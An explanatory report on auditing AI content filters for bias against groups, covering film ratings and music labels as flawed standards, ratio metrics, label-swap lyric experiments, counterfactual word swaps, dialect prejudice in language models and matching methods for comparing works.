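Operators also have legitimate reasons to apply different standards. *Evaluating Criterion-Conditioned Behaviour of Large Language Models in Content Moderation* (2026) tested models against several written criteria. One allows text in which violence or sex appears only briefly or incidentally. Another treats blocking a request for mentioning a harmful procedure as a mistake, although, according to the study, many real services might reasonably block such a request.

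Filters may also be designed to detect different kinds of content. *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (2026) compared four training-data filters with three guardrail models. Among the sentences the filters missed, 69% of Llama Guard's verdicts concerned intellectual property or privacy, which none of the four filters was designed to detect. Age ratings can't be used to check whether such verdicts are correct.

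#### Film ratings

A board of parents rates American films for the Motion Picture Association (MPA), which represents the major studios. In the MPA's *American Parents' Views on Movie Ratings* (2026), a survey of 1,502 parents of children aged 5 to 16, 83% agreed that the ratings were accurate. That is reassuring about the average film, but it doesn't show that the board treats films about different groups alike.

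The survey's more specific questions suggest how a gap could arise. About 72% of parents thought racially motivated violence was inappropriate in a PG-13 film, and 40% thought the same of war violence. For language, 31% would accept the n-word at PG-13, compared with 43% for the "F-word". If the board follows parents' views, as it aims to, a film about a lynching is more likely to get an R than a film about a battle. More films about racism would then be left out of the set that should pass, even if the board applied its standards consistently.

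Parents were also more worried about sex than violence. On average, 59% were very or extremely concerned about each kind of sexual content, compared with 45% for violence. The ratings also seem to be stricter about sex. MPR News' *Motion picture group defends movie ratings system* (2013) described research which found that gun violence in the most popular PG-13 films had tripled since 1985 and rivaled the level in R-rated films. If PG-13 is the standard for what should pass, the chosen works may therefore contain a lot of gun violence but little sex.

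Critics have long accused the board of judging gay themes more strictly. Salon's *Was an R-rated gay teen comedy screwed by the MPAA?* (2014) discussed *G.B.F.*, which got an R even though its director pointed out that it had no violence, nudity or "F-bomb". One film can't establish a pattern. The board's methods also remained mostly unclear to outsiders even after the association published a study of parents' views, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Famously secretive, MPAA pulls back the curtain on ratings* (2018). The association said then that context was key and denied treating male nudity more harshly than female nudity.

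The evidence of uneven treatment between studios is better. In *The Ratings Game* (2011), David Waguespack and Olav Sorenson compared films with similar amounts of sex, violence and swearing, as scored by the parents' website Kids-in-Mind. Films from the association's member studios got more lenient ratings than independent films, and films by well-connected producers and directors also got more lenient ratings. Sorenson said in the Robert H. Smith School of Business' *New Research Finds Bias in Hollywood's Parental Guidance Ratings for Movies* (2010) that an independent film with a moderate content score might be twice as likely to get an R.

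Yale Alumni Magazine, which put the sample at 2,404 films, reported that big-studio films on the borderline between PG-13 and R were 26 percent less likely to get an R. That sounds like a smaller effect, though the two figures could agree if the magazine meant percentage points. The content scores are one website's judgement and may miss details that matter to the board. If independent companies make a larger share of the films about some minority, the bias Waguespack and Sorenson found would still affect an audit of films about that minority.

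Stricter ratings for one group can make a filter look better for that group. Suppose 100 gay romance films and 100 straight ones have exactly the same range of sexual content, and a filter flags the 30 most explicit in each group. The ratings board gives an R to the 20 most explicit straight films and the 40 most explicit gay films, and the audit leaves out the R-rated films. Among the rest, the filter has flagged 10 of the 80 straight films (12.5%) and none of the 60 gay ones. The filter treated both groups identically, but an auditor who trusted the ratings would report a bias against straight films.

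#### Warning labels on music

Gallup noted that the music industry itself decides which albums get a parental-advisory label. In *Genre of music and lyrical content*, Ballard, Dodson and Bazzini (1999) summarized earlier work and wrote that most labels went to rap and heavy metal. Explicit pop and country songs rarely got one, while some rap and metal albums were labeled despite containing nothing objectionable. These observations come from the CD era, and practice may have changed.

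Heijne's counts show that rap contains more swearing, so a higher rate of labelling isn't unfair in itself. Someone would have to compare rap and country songs with similar lyrics to find out whether the labelling is unfair. If the pattern Ballard and colleagues described still holds, treating unlabelled songs as the ones that should pass would produce the same distortion as in the film example. Mild rap songs with undeserved labels would be excluded from the test, while unlabelled country songs with swearing would be included and count as false positives when the filter flagged them.

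As Heijne pointed out, the label is also just a yes or no and doesn't record what the objection was. That matters because genres differ in more than swearing. Pacific Standard's *Pop Music Lyrics Are More Violent Than Those in Hip-Hop* described a study in which hip-hop had the most profanity and misogyny, but pop had more violence than hip-hop. An auditor could therefore rank genres differently depending on whether the standard is strict about violence or about swearing.

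### Measuring the gap

Proebsting and colleagues calculated each group's false positive rate and divided it by the rate for all texts in the dataset, including the group's own. They called the result speech suppression, and a value above 1 means the service wrongly flags the group's texts more often than average. For services that return scores, they took each text's highest category score and divided each group's median by the overall median.

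Dividing a group's false positive rate by the overall rate makes the gap look smaller, because the group's own false positives raise the overall rate. Suppose 13% of the works that should pass belong to a group, and the filter flags 20% of them and 10% of the others. The overall rate is 0.13 × 20% + 0.87 × 10% = 11.3%, so the ratio is 20 / 11.3 = 1.77, although the filter flags the group's works at twice the rate of the others.

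If a group makes up a share *p* of the works and the filter flags it *R* times as often as the others, the published ratio will be *R* / (1 + *p*(*R* − 1)). The same treatment therefore produces a smaller ratio for a larger group. For example, a group that is flagged twice as often as the others and makes up half the works would get a ratio of 1.33. Women were the largest group in the newer data, at 13% of texts, and OpenAI's ratio for them was 2.95. If women's share of the texts that should pass was also 13%, that ratio corresponds to about 4.2 times the rate for all other texts.

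### What Proebsting and colleagues found

The older data consisted of 543,859 comments, tweets and template sentences. The newer data consisted of 23,722 texts, including the film plots, the television synopses and a test set that OpenAI had published for its own moderation work. The overall false positive rates were much lower on the newer data: 3% for OpenAI's flags, 6% for Llama Guard and 8% for Anthropic, compared with 20%, 20% and 60% on the older data. The ratios for the newer data were as follows:

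| Group | OpenAI | Llama Guard | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 5.05 | 1.49 | 2.96 |
| Non-Christian | 4.35 | 2.35 | 2.26 |
| Women | 2.95 | 0.51 | 1.46 |
| Non-white | 2.95 | 0.57 | 1.53 |
| Disability | 2.88 | 0.56 | 1.28 |
| Straight | 1.98 | 0.82 | 0.71 |
| White | 1.75 | 0.48 | 1.09 |
| LGBT | 1.64 | 0.98 | 1.32 |
| Christian | 1.51 | 1.02 | 1.13 |

The most consistent result was that non-Christian texts did worse than Christian ones on all three services. For OpenAI, all nine groups had ratios above 1, which is possible because many texts belonged to no group. Perspective, which returns scores, came closest to equal treatment, with a worst ratio of 1.22 on the newer data and 1.58 on the older data.

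Google's worst ratio on the newer data, 3.58 for non-Christian texts, is harder to interpret. Its service scores text for topics such as health, finance, and "religion and belief" as well as for toxicity, and the team used the highest score in any category. Non-Christian texts scored high for religion and belief. A high score there is correct for a film about Islam, and an operator who blocks only toxic or sexual text would ignore it.

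The team also used regression to estimate the effect of each feature while holding the others constant. The features were the nine group labels, the length of the text, whether a slur or slang term had triggered a label, and whether the text came from the newer data. Among the group labels, the non-Christian label had the largest effect on all three services that return flags. It multiplied the odds of a wrong flag by about 3 for OpenAI, 4 for Anthropic and 5 for Llama Guard. The labels for women, men and white people also raised the odds on all three services, while the straight label didn't raise them on any.

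These estimates mostly describe comments and tweets, which made up about 96% of the data. The regression also did not account for how much violence, sex or swearing a text contained. If texts about a non-Christian religion mention terrorism or persecution more often, the estimated effect of the religion label will include the effect of those mentions.

The template sentences, from Dixon and colleagues, avoid this problem because only the identity word changes. On these sentences, OpenAI's ratio was 3.59 for LGBT terms and 1.83 for straight ones, but at or near zero for the other seven groups. OpenAI had trained its filter with sentences of this kind, and the training seems to have failed for sexual orientation. Still, the filter flagged only 79 of about 7,400 harmless LGBT sentences, or roughly 1%. Anthropic's worst ratio was 5.15, for white people, and Perspective's was 3.6, for LGBT terms.

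Proebsting and colleagues concluded that identity words cause at least some of the over-flagging. They acknowledged that they couldn't draw the same conclusion about the film and television results, because texts about different groups also differ in other ways. They ran each text only once, although Mahomed and colleagues had found repeated runs useful in an earlier audit of television episodes.

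### Why men scored worst

Surprisingly, men had the worst ratio on both OpenAI and Anthropic. The word itself can't be the reason at OpenAI, whose ratio for men on the template sentences was zero. In the regression, the men's label had a smaller effect than the women's label on all three services that return flags.

Violence is probably part of the explanation. For each service, the team read 50 wrongly flagged or high-scoring texts from the newer data, and found violence in 32 of Anthropic's, 30 of Google's and 29 of OpenAI's. Many were synopses with shootings or other action that the ratings allow for thirteen-year-olds. The way the team chose films about men may have favored violent plots, since films about kings and princes tend to involve wars and murdered heirs. Whether these flags are mistakes also depends on the ratings, which are lenient about violence, and many of the flags would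 be correct by a stricter standard.

Using PG-ok instead leaves too few flags to settle the matter. OpenAI's worst ratio for film plots under that standard was 2.43, for LGBT films, and it was based on a single false positive.

A more mundane cause is that the newer data combined five collections, and OpenAI's filter flagged some of them far more often than others. The first column of figures below is an estimate based on the team's published ratios and counts, while the other two come directly from its counts of labelled texts.

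| Collection | Wrongly flagged by OpenAI | Share of men's texts | Share of LGBT texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's own test set | 14% | 49% | 7% |
| Film plots | 7% | 42% | 22% |
| Long TV synopses (IMDb) | 9% | 4% | 13% |
| Medium TV synopses (Wikipedia) | 1.5% | 3% | 20% |
| Short TV synopses (TMDB) | 0.3% | 3% | 37% |

Almost half of the men's texts came from the collection with the highest rate, and few came from the short synopses that OpenAI's filter hardly ever flagged. If the filter had treated every group alike within each collection, this mixture would still have given men's texts a ratio of about 3.3 and LGBT texts about 1.3. The estimate is rough because it assumes that the texts that should pass were spread across collections in the same way as all labelled texts, but it suggests that the mixture accounts for much of the men's ratio of 5.05.

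The results for film plots alone support this. By the PG-13 standard, OpenAI's worst ratio there was 1.64, for non-Christian films, so the ratio for films about men can't have been higher. An auditor who combines collections should report the ratios for each one separately, or at least give every group the same mix of collections.

### Summaries and full texts

The television results also vary with the length of the synopsis. OpenAI's filter wrongly flagged about 0.3% of the short synopses and 9% of the long ones, although both sets describe first-season episodes from the same list of popular shows. Longer synopses have more room for detail about how someone died, but the sets don't contain exactly the same episodes, so length may not explain the whole difference.

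A very short summary can distort a work in the opposite way. One synopsis that Anthropic's model wrongly flagged is a single sentence about the murder of a call girl. The murder may take up two minutes of the episode, but the filter received no other text. Under the criterion that lets incidental violence pass, an operator might reasonably block the synopsis and allow the script.

Summaries also leave out most of the language that caused problems in the audits of tweets. A Wikipedia editor describes a film in standard English, whatever dialect its characters speak, and is unlikely to repeat the slurs they use. Plot summaries therefore test reasonably well whether a filter reacts to a film's subject, but they reveal little about how it would treat the dialogue. The age rating applies to the complete film, so it is a better standard for a full script than for a paragraph about the plot.

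Song lyrics are short enough to test whole. For films and novels, an auditor could run both the summary and the full text of a smaller set of works through the filter. If a gap between groups appears in the scripts but not in the summaries, the dialogue is a likely cause, though scenes that the summaries leave out may also explain it.

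## Testing the same text under different labels, names or dialects

Proebsting and colleagues couldn't tell whether identity caused the gaps they measured on film plots, because the films also differed in other ways. An auditor can avoid this problem by running the same text through a filter twice and changing only one feature, such as the genre on its label, the author's name, an identity word or the dialect. The two versions are called a matched pair because they are alike in everything judged relevant except the feature under study. Psychologists tested people this way long before anyone tested AI, and several of their experiments used song lyrics.

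### Violent lyrics with a rap or country label

In 1996 the social psychologist Carrie Fried published an experiment with lines from "Bad Man's Blunder", a song by the folk group the Kingston Trio in which the singer shoots a deputy and runs. She told some readers that the lines came from a rap song and others that they came from a country song. Those who thought they were reading rap found the lines more threatening and offensive. Casado, who writes about the use of rap lyrics in court, describes a third group, whom Fried told about the original folk singers. According to *Imagining Violent Criminals* (Dunbar and Kubrin, 2018), Fried had checked beforehand that people couldn't easily identify the genre.

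Dunbar, Kubrin and Scurich (2016), in *The Threatening Nature of “Rap” Music*, repeated the test to see whether the effect had outlasted the public alarm about rap in the 1990s. They recruited 126, 244 and 325 American adults online for three studies, and in the second and third they left out 24 people who knew the song. The second study used "A Boy Named Sue", recorded by Johnny Cash. When they showed its lines to 35 other people without a label, 34% guessed country, 20% rap and 20% rock.

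Each reader saw one label and rated 14 statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 9 (strongly agree). The statements covered how offensive or dangerous the song was, whether it needed warning labels or other regulation, and whether the songwriter was describing real events. The average of all 14 measured the reader's overall negative reaction. (The averages for the first study below are calculated from the published scores for each statement.)

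| Song | Readers analysed | Rap label | Country label | No label | Effect size (*d*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Bad Man's Blunder" | 126 | 4.1 | 3.5 | not tested | 0.37 |
| "A Boy Named Sue" | 231 | 4.7 | 4.2 | not tested | 0.32 |
| "Bad Man's Blunder" | 314 | 4.7 | 4.1 | 4.1 | 0.31 |

The effect size *d* is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual scores vary. With a *d* of 0.35, a random reader who saw the rap label would score the song more harshly than one who saw the country label about 60% of the time. If labels made no difference, the probability of getting results at least this strong would be about 4%, 2% and 3% for the three studies. Three similar estimates from two songs are fairly convincing, although no single study is conclusive. In the third study, readers who saw no label reacted much like those who saw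 the country label, so the rap label seems to have made readers harsher, rather than the country label making them kinder.

The effect was less consistent for individual kinds of statement. Readers found the "rap" lyrics significantly more offensive only in the third study, and significantly more autobiographical only in the first two. They wanted more regulation of the "rap" song in all three. The largest difference in the first study was in whether readers would object to a younger sibling or child hearing the song. Their ratings averaged 4.6 with the country label and 6.0 with the rap label. The people who put warning labels on albums normally know the genre too, so they may react the same way.

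The readers weren't necessarily irrational, because they judged "the song" after seeing only a few lines. Someone who believes that rap is generally more violent than country might expect worse in the missing verses. Dunbar and colleagues didn't test whether such beliefs are accurate, and they described earlier research on the question as mixed. An auditor can remove most of this ambiguity by supplying the complete lyrics.

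In the third study, the team also told readers whether the songwriter was Black or white. This made no detectable difference under any of the labels, but with roughly 157 readers for each race, the study could easily have missed a small effect. By a rough calculation, the result doesn't rule out a race effect of about 0.2, compared with 0.31 for genre. Readers may also have tried not to seem prejudiced once they were told the songwriter's race.

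Dunbar and Kubrin then asked 548 people to judge the songwriter instead of the song. They added a heavy metal label because metal also has a reputation for violence. On a 1-to-7 scale of bad character, the supposed rapper averaged 4.79, the metal songwriter 4.49 and the country songwriter 4.34 (*d* = 0.33). Readers were also more likely to think the rapper belonged to a gang or had a criminal record.

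Some readers also saw a photograph of the songwriter. Ratings averaged 4.79 when the photograph showed a white man and 4.63 when it showed a Black man, which is not a significant difference. However, the researchers had chosen two faces that an earlier panel rated equally negatively. If people tend to see Black men as more dangerous, a Black man who gets the same rating as a white man probably looks milder in other respects. Matching the faces this way could cancel part of the bias the researchers were looking for. They also used only one photograph for each race.

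Among readers who saw no photograph of the songwriter, 81% of those who saw the rap label imagined a Black man or woman, while 98% of the country group and 92% of the metal group imagined someone white. Readers who imagined a Black songwriter gave an average score of 4.63, compared with 4.04 among those who imagined a white one. Almost everyone who imagined a Black songwriter had seen the rap label, so the effects of genre and imagined race can't be separated. An auditor who finds that a filter reacts to the word "rap" has the same problem, because the word itself suggests a Black artist.

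Changing a text's label only tests the label's effect if readers believe it. In *Character judgements of rap music fans*, Putter, Miller and colleagues (2026) asked 504 people in Australia and the United States to judge a fictional Black teenager whose favourite song had violent, misogynistic lyrics. They labelled the song as rap, metal, pop or electronic dance music, or gave no genre. The label made no significant difference to how capable of murder or how sexually aggressive readers thought the teenager was. But the lyrics were rap, written by a defendant in a murder trial, and 81% of readers identified them as rap when asked, including 90% of those who had seen the pop label. The result is therefore weak evidence that genre labels don't matter.

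### Running the label test on an AI filter

Researchers could easily run the same test on a filter instead of human readers. Nobody seems to have published such a test with song lyrics, though a little-known one may exist.

The label test makes sense only for filters that receive a label, such as chat models and guardrail models whose prompts include a work's title, artist or genre. A toxicity classifier or moderation endpoint usually receives the lyrics alone, so the "rap" and "country" versions are the same input. Such a filter can react only to the words, though the words may indicate the genre. *Love Me, Love Me, Say (and Write!) that You Love Me* (2019) describes a list of 32 words that detected explicit lyrics about as well as a far more complex language model. About half the words, including "glock", "thug" and "pimp", were typical of rap. An auditor could type "this is a rap song"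 above the lyrics, but if the operator never does so, the result won't show how the filter behaves in use.

#### Choosing the lyrics

The auditor needs lyrics that could plausibly be from either genre. The auditor can check this by asking the model, in a separate conversation, to classify the lyrics by genre without a label. If it almost always classifies them as rap, a country label will probably fail, as it did with Putter and colleagues' readers. Dunbar and colleagues could use one song per study because they had hundreds of readers. A single filter is more like a single reader, so the auditor needs many songs.

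Famous songs are less suitable for testing models than for testing people. Only 13 of the 244 people in the second study knew "A Boy Named Sue", but a large language model has probably seen its lyrics with Cash's name many times in training. If an auditor labels the lyrics as rap, the model might ignore the label and rely on what it has learned about the song. The auditor would then find little or no label effect, even if the model treats unfamiliar rap more harshly.

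To guard against this, the auditor can ask in another conversation who wrote the lyrics and what line comes next, then drop any song the model recognises. A model may answer both questions wrongly and still have learned something about the song. Newly written lyrics are safer, but they lack the record of public acceptance that makes published works useful.

#### Writing the labels

The two prompts should be identical except for the label. For example, the auditor could write "These are the complete lyrics of a country song. Are they suitable for a thirteen-year-old?" and replace "country" with "rap". A version without a genre shows which label changes the verdict. A heavy metal version helps show whether the model is harsh on rap in particular or on any genre with a violent reputation. The auditor should also repeat the test with several wordings of the question.

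An auditor can test names by keeping the genre fixed and changing the artist's name. Invented names are better than real ones, which the filter may recognize. Names also suggest an artist's age and social class, so a single pair of names is a weak basis for conclusions about race. Using many names for each group makes it less likely that one name's associations will decide the result.

#### Order and repeats

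Each person in the lyric experiments saw only one label, since anyone who saw both would probably have guessed the purpose. A model can judge both versions in separate conversations, with no record of the first when it judges the second. Auditors can therefore compare the same model's two judgments of each song, which removes the differences between readers that Dunbar and colleagues had to average out.

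Putting both versions in one prompt can change the result. Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026), in *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, found that models often showed a larger bias when they compared two dialects directly. Most content filters judge one item at a time, so separate conversations are usually closer to real use. If an operator asks a model to rank works, the auditor should put the rap version first in half the prompts and second in the other half. Otherwise, a preference for whichever version comes first could be mistaken for a label effect.

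A chat model's answer can change between identical runs, so the auditor should ask each question several times. Kondapally and colleagues used five runs and kept the majority verdict, which simplifies the data but can hide a difference. If a model flags a song in three of five runs with a country label and in all five with a rap label, the majority verdict is the same for both. Recording the share of runs that end in a flag preserves the difference.

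#### Counting the result

Suppose an auditor tests 200 songs under both labels and decides in advance that the answer "unsuitable" counts as a flag:

| | Flagged as country | Not flagged as country |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged as rap | 30 songs | 14 songs |
| Not flagged as rap | 4 songs | 152 songs |

The filter flags 44 songs (22%) with the rap label and 34 (17%) with the country label. The difference comes entirely from the 18 discordant pairs, in which the filter flags only one version. Reporting only the two percentages would hide the four songs flagged only with the country label. If the filter returns scores as well as flags, the auditor should also compare the scores, because a label may raise every score without pushing many songs over the threshold.

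### Swapping identity words

An auditor can also change words inside the text. Jigsaw did this with invented template sentences. Garg, Perot and colleagues (2018) did it with real comments as well, using the same list of 50 identity terms, in *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness*. They call their test counterfactual token fairness, where a token is a word or part of a word.

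Let *x* be a comment and *f*(*x*) its toxicity score, from 0 to 1. A program makes altered versions of the comment, each called *x′*, by swapping one identity term for another. The classifier passes the test on that comment if

|*f*(*x*) − *f*(*x′*)| ≤ *ε* for every *x′*,

where *ε* is the largest difference the auditor will accept. To measure how badly a classifier fails, the auditor calculates the gap:

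gap(*x*) = the average of |*f*(*x*) − *f*(*x′*)| over all *x′*.

Garg and colleagues' unrepaired classifier scored "Some people are gay" at 0.98. With "Muslim" in place of "gay" the score was 0.46, with "Jewish" 0.28, with "Christian" 0.04 and with "straight" 0.02. The gap is the average absolute difference between a sentence's score and the scores of its substitutes. For the original sentence, using only these five terms, it is (0.52 + 0.70 + 0.94 + 0.96) / 4 = 0.78. The gap for "Some people are straight" is 0.42, even though that sentence had the lowest score. Because the formula ignores the direction of each difference, a large gap doesn't show which group is worse off, so an auditor looking for disparate impact also needs the scores for each group.

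The average gap on real, harmless comments was 0.14. The simplest repair the team tried replaced every listed identity term with the same placeholder, which reduced the gap for those terms to zero. "Some people are gay" and "Some people are straight" then both scored 0.61, which is equal treatment but not a good result. For terms not on the list, the gap barely changed, from 0.091 to 0.090.

Another repair penalised the classifier during training whenever it scored two versions of a comment differently. At its strongest setting, the penalty reduced the gap to 0.002 for the listed terms but only to 0.076 for the others. An auditor who swaps only well-known terms like "gay" and "straight" may be testing the words a developer has already corrected for.

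#### Words without a counterpart

Equal scores aren't always correct. People often use "That's so gay" as an insult, while "That's so straight" has no such history. Garg and colleagues call these asymmetric pairs and tried to avoid them by focusing on harmless comments, where they expected fewer. They acknowledged that this doesn't always work, because replacing one word turns "black power" into "white power".

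Training a classifier to give equal scores to texts that differ only in the group they mention can make it miss toxic comments. The classifier with the strongest repair missed 83 that the original had caught, and one of the researchers judged that 27 of those were asymmetric, meaning that changing the group changed whether the comment was toxic. Reclaimed slurs are probably the hardest case for an auditor of rap lyrics, because no word for white people has a comparable history. Replacing the n-word with "friend" removes both a slur and a reference to race, so the auditor can't tell which of them affected the score.

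Other swaps produce nonsense. A program that exchanges "straight" for "gay" will also turn "a straight road" into "a gay road". To turn "Christians go to church" into a natural sentence about Jews, it would have to change "church" as well as "Christians". *Counterfactual Multi-Token Fairness in Text Classification* (2022) extends the method to texts with several identity words. Garg and colleagues, however, measured their gaps only on comments of at most ten tokens, because swaps are more likely to make sense in short texts.

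Swapping is much harder in novels. To turn a man's husband into his wife, the auditor must change pronouns and names throughout, and a plot in which he fears arrest for the relationship may stop making sense. Short passages in which nothing else depends on the couple's sex are easier to swap, but a filter may treat them fairly and still over-flag the rest of the book. Garg and colleagues showed that a classifier can, in principle, score every swapped pair alike and still make more mistakes in the contexts where one group usually appears. For example, a filter could treat "gay" and "straight" identically and still flag every scene set at a drag show.

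### Rewriting text in another dialect

Sociolinguists have long studied prejudice about speech with the "matched guise" technique, in which people listen to recordings in two languages or dialects and judge the speakers. Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues adapted it for language models in *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality* (2024). They used 2,019 tweets in African American English, each with a translation into standard American English. One tweet begins "I be so happy when I wake up from a bad dream", and its translation begins "I am so happy when I wake up from a bad dream".

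The team put each version into prompts such as "A person who says '…' tends to be" and measured how likely the model was to continue with a particular adjective. If "lazy" is more probable after the African American English version, the model associates the word with the dialect. They tested several wordings of the prompt on 12 models, from versions of GPT-2 to GPT-4.

GPT-4 associated African American English most strongly with "suspicious", "aggressive", "loud", "rude" and "ignorant". When the researchers asked it directly about African Americans, its top adjectives were "passionate", "intelligent", "ambitious", "artistic" and "brilliant". A test that labels a text with its author's race could therefore miss a model's bias against the author's dialect, so an auditor concerned with both kinds of bias needs to test race labels and dialect separately.

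In another experiment, the models judged a defendant accused of an unspecified crime, based only on a text the defendant had written. They convicted 68.7% of the time when the text was in African American English and 62.1% when it was in standard English. When the crime was first-degree murder, they chose the death penalty in 27.7% and 22.8% of cases, respectively. These figures combine the translated pairs with a second set of unrelated tweets in each dialect, so differences in topic could explain part of the gap. The researchers reported that the two sets gave broadly consistent results.

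Hofmann and colleagues tested whether a general bias against any text that departs from standard English, or against dialects in general, could explain the models' results, and concluded that neither could. They also tested individual features of the dialect, such as "finna" for "about to", "ain't", and "-in" in place of "-ing". Every feature they examined triggered the stereotypes, some much more strongly than others.

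These findings concern how models judge a speaker, whereas a content filter judges whether a text is acceptable. A model might rate a writer as rude and still let the text through. To test the filter itself, an auditor would send it both versions of each tweet and count the pairs in which it flags only one. The earlier tweet audits measured flags, but they compared different tweets by different people.

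#### Newer models

Kondapally and colleagues ran the same 2,019 pairs on Llama-3.1-8B, DeepSeek-V3 and a small OpenAI model. The models rated each tweet from 1 to 5 on 12 traits, such as politeness and intelligence. When they saw one tweet at a time, all three rated the standard English versions as more articulate, with effect sizes between 0.59 and 0.69. The models also rated the African American English versions as ruder and more aggressive, though these differences were smaller. Informal spelling could explain the lower articulation scores, but it is a less natural explanation for the ratings of rudeness and aggression, which matter more to a content filter.

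The gaps usually grew when the models saw both versions together, with DeepSeek-V3's effect sizes rising by an average of 52%. Labeling each tweet's dialect widened the gaps further for DeepSeek-V3 and the OpenAI model in these direct comparisons, but slightly reduced them for Llama and DeepSeek-V3 when the models saw one tweet at a time. Kondapally and colleagues presented the increase as contrary to Hofmann and colleagues' findings, but Hofmann's team had asked about African Americans in general rather than labeling the dialect of individual tweets.

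The team also trained Llama to give both versions of a tweet the same scores. This narrowed the gap for about half the traits when the model rated tweets separately, but widened it for eight of the 12 when the model compared tweets directly. A fix that works for one kind of prompt may therefore not work for another. All three models came out in 2024, so the results may not apply to models of late 2026.

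#### Unnatural text and changed meaning

In all 2,019 pairs, the African American English version is an original tweet and the standard English version is a crowd worker's translation. A translator may fix typing errors or write a sentence nobody would tweet, and those changes, rather than the dialect, could explain a difference in the model's scores. An auditor can check by having speakers of African American English translate some standard English tweets into their dialect. If the same dialect still does worse, the translators' tidying is a less likely explanation. Paraphrasing a text within its own dialect would also show how much rewording alone changes the scores.

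The tweets are also unusually rich in dialect, because the collection includes only tweets that a statistical model assigned to African American English with 99.9% confidence. Hofmann and colleagues found stronger stereotypes when a text had more features of the dialect, so the effects may be smaller for writers who use the dialect lightly, as many novelists do in dialogue.

A translation can also remove words that a filter would flag anyway, such as the mild swear word in Sap and colleagues' example tweet, "I saw his ass yesterday". An auditor who finds a gap on such pairs can't tell whether the filter penalises the dialect's grammar or just that word. It helps to add a third version that keeps the swear word and standardises everything else. This tweet has nothing else to standardise, so it can't be used to test grammar.

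Song lyrics are harder to translate than tweets because rewording can break the rhyme and rhythm, leaving a text that no longer resembles a song. Changing one feature at a time disrupts the lyrics less. For example, an auditor could restore the "g" in every "-in" ending of a rap verse and leave the rest unchanged.

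## Matching different works to each other

Word swaps rarely work in whole novels, so an auditor who wants to test complete works has to compare different works. To make the comparison fairer, the auditor pairs each work tied to one group with a work tied to another, matching them on the features likely to affect a filter, and then compares the flags within the pairs.

Statisticians developed matching mainly to estimate the effects of treatments that people hadn't received at random. *Matching Methods for Causal Inference* (Stuart, 2010) notes that researchers also use it to study differences that don't come from a treatment, such as racial disparities. A filter audit is closer to the second use, since nobody assigns a finished song to be hip-hop or country.

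### Choosing the features

Stuart advises researchers to match on every feature known to be related to both the group and the outcome. For a filter audit, these might include length, violence, sexual content and the age of the intended reader. Leaving out an important feature usually does more damage than including an irrelevant one. Studies that match on only a few convenient features, such as demographics, generally perform poorly.

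She makes an exception for anything the treatment may have changed. The equivalent in a filter audit is any feature that is part of what the auditor wants to test. If the auditor matches Black and white authors' novels on how much dialect they contain, the audit can no longer detect a penalty for dialect. Age ratings are risky too, because any bias in the ratings would carry over into the pairs. Profanity is a harder case, because swearing can be both a fair reason for a flag and part of how a group speaks.

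Sometimes no choice of features will help. Stuart gives the example of a study in which all the adolescents who use drugs heavily also drink heavily, so the researchers can't separate the effects of the two habits. An auditor would have the same problem if every film about Black characters in the sample were about slavery and none of the other films were.

The auditor should choose the pairs before looking at any flags. Otherwise the auditor could try many sets of pairs and keep the one that gives the desired result, or be suspected of doing so. If the filter has already run, someone who hasn't seen the results can do the matching.

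### An invented example with eight songs

Matching exactly on every feature quickly becomes impossible. Stuart cites a 1947 study by Chapin that started with 671 people in one group and 523 in the other, and found only 23 pairs that matched on six characteristics. Auditors can instead match exactly on a few features and set a caliper, or maximum permitted difference, on the others.

Suppose an auditor has eight invented songs, four hip-hop and four country, none with an explicit-content label. To be paired, a hip-hop song and a country song must come from the same decade. Their lengths may differ by up to 100 words, their violence scores (which readers assign from 0 to 10) by up to 2 points, and their popularity scores (from 0 to 100) by up to 20 points.

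| Song | Genre | Decade | Words | Violence | Popularity | Partner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H1 | Hip-hop | 1990s | 420 | 5 | 60 | C2 |
| H2 | Hip-hop | 1990s | 480 | 6 | 70 | C1 |
| H3 | Hip-hop | 2010s | 400 | 3 | 75 | C3 |
| H4 | Hip-hop | 2010s | 780 | 8 | 80 | None |
| C1 | Country | 1990s | 400 | 5 | 65 | H2 |
| C2 | Country | 1990s | 340 | 4 | 55 | H1 |
| C3 | Country | 2010s | 370 | 2 | 70 | H3 |
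| C4 | Country | 2010s | 300 | 0 | 85 | None |

The auditor compares possible partners by dividing each difference by its caliper and adding the results. H1 and C1 differ by 20 words, no violence points and 5 popularity points, so their distance is 0.2 + 0 + 0.25 = 0.45. The distance between H1 and C2 is 1.55, so C1 is the better partner for H1.

The table nevertheless pairs H1 with C2. A greedy algorithm, which gives each song in turn the closest partner still available, would pair H1 with C1. H2 would then have no partner, because it is 140 words longer than C2. An optimal algorithm chooses all the pairs together. If the auditor sets it to keep as many songs as possible, it pairs H1 with C2 and H2 with C1, although the distance within each pair is 1.55.

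The auditor could also match both hip-hop songs to C1, which statisticians call matching with replacement. Both songs would then have a permitted partner, but any peculiarity of C1 would count twice. *Text and Causal Inference* (2020) lists whether to allow replacement among the decisions a researcher must make, along with greedy or optimal matching, the caliper width and the number of partners per item. Each choice can change the result, so the auditor should report them all.

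None of these algorithms finds a match for H4. Its closest candidate in length, C3, is 410 words shorter and scores 6 points lower for violence.

### Checking balance

Pairs that satisfy every caliper can still add up to two unequal groups. The usual check is the standardised mean difference, which works like the effect size *d* in the lyric experiments:

*d* = (average of group 1 − average of group 2) / √((*s*₁² + *s*₂²) / 2)

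Here *s*₁ and *s*₂ are the groups' standard deviations. For a yes-or-no feature, such as whether a book contains a sex scene, each group's average is the proportion *p* of works with that feature, and its *s*² is *p*(1 − *p*). Because the result has no units, the auditor can compare the balance on word counts with the balance on violence.

The table below gives the results for the invented songs. Both columns of standardised differences use the spread of the original eight songs, so any change between them comes only from the averages.

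| Feature | Averages before (hip-hop, country) | *d* before | Averages after (hip-hop, country) | *d* after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words | 520, 353 | 1.30 | 433, 370 | 0.49 |
| Violence | 5.5, 2.8 | 1.28 | 4.7, 3.7 | 0.46 |
| Popularity | 71, 69 | 0.23 | 68, 63 | 0.47 |

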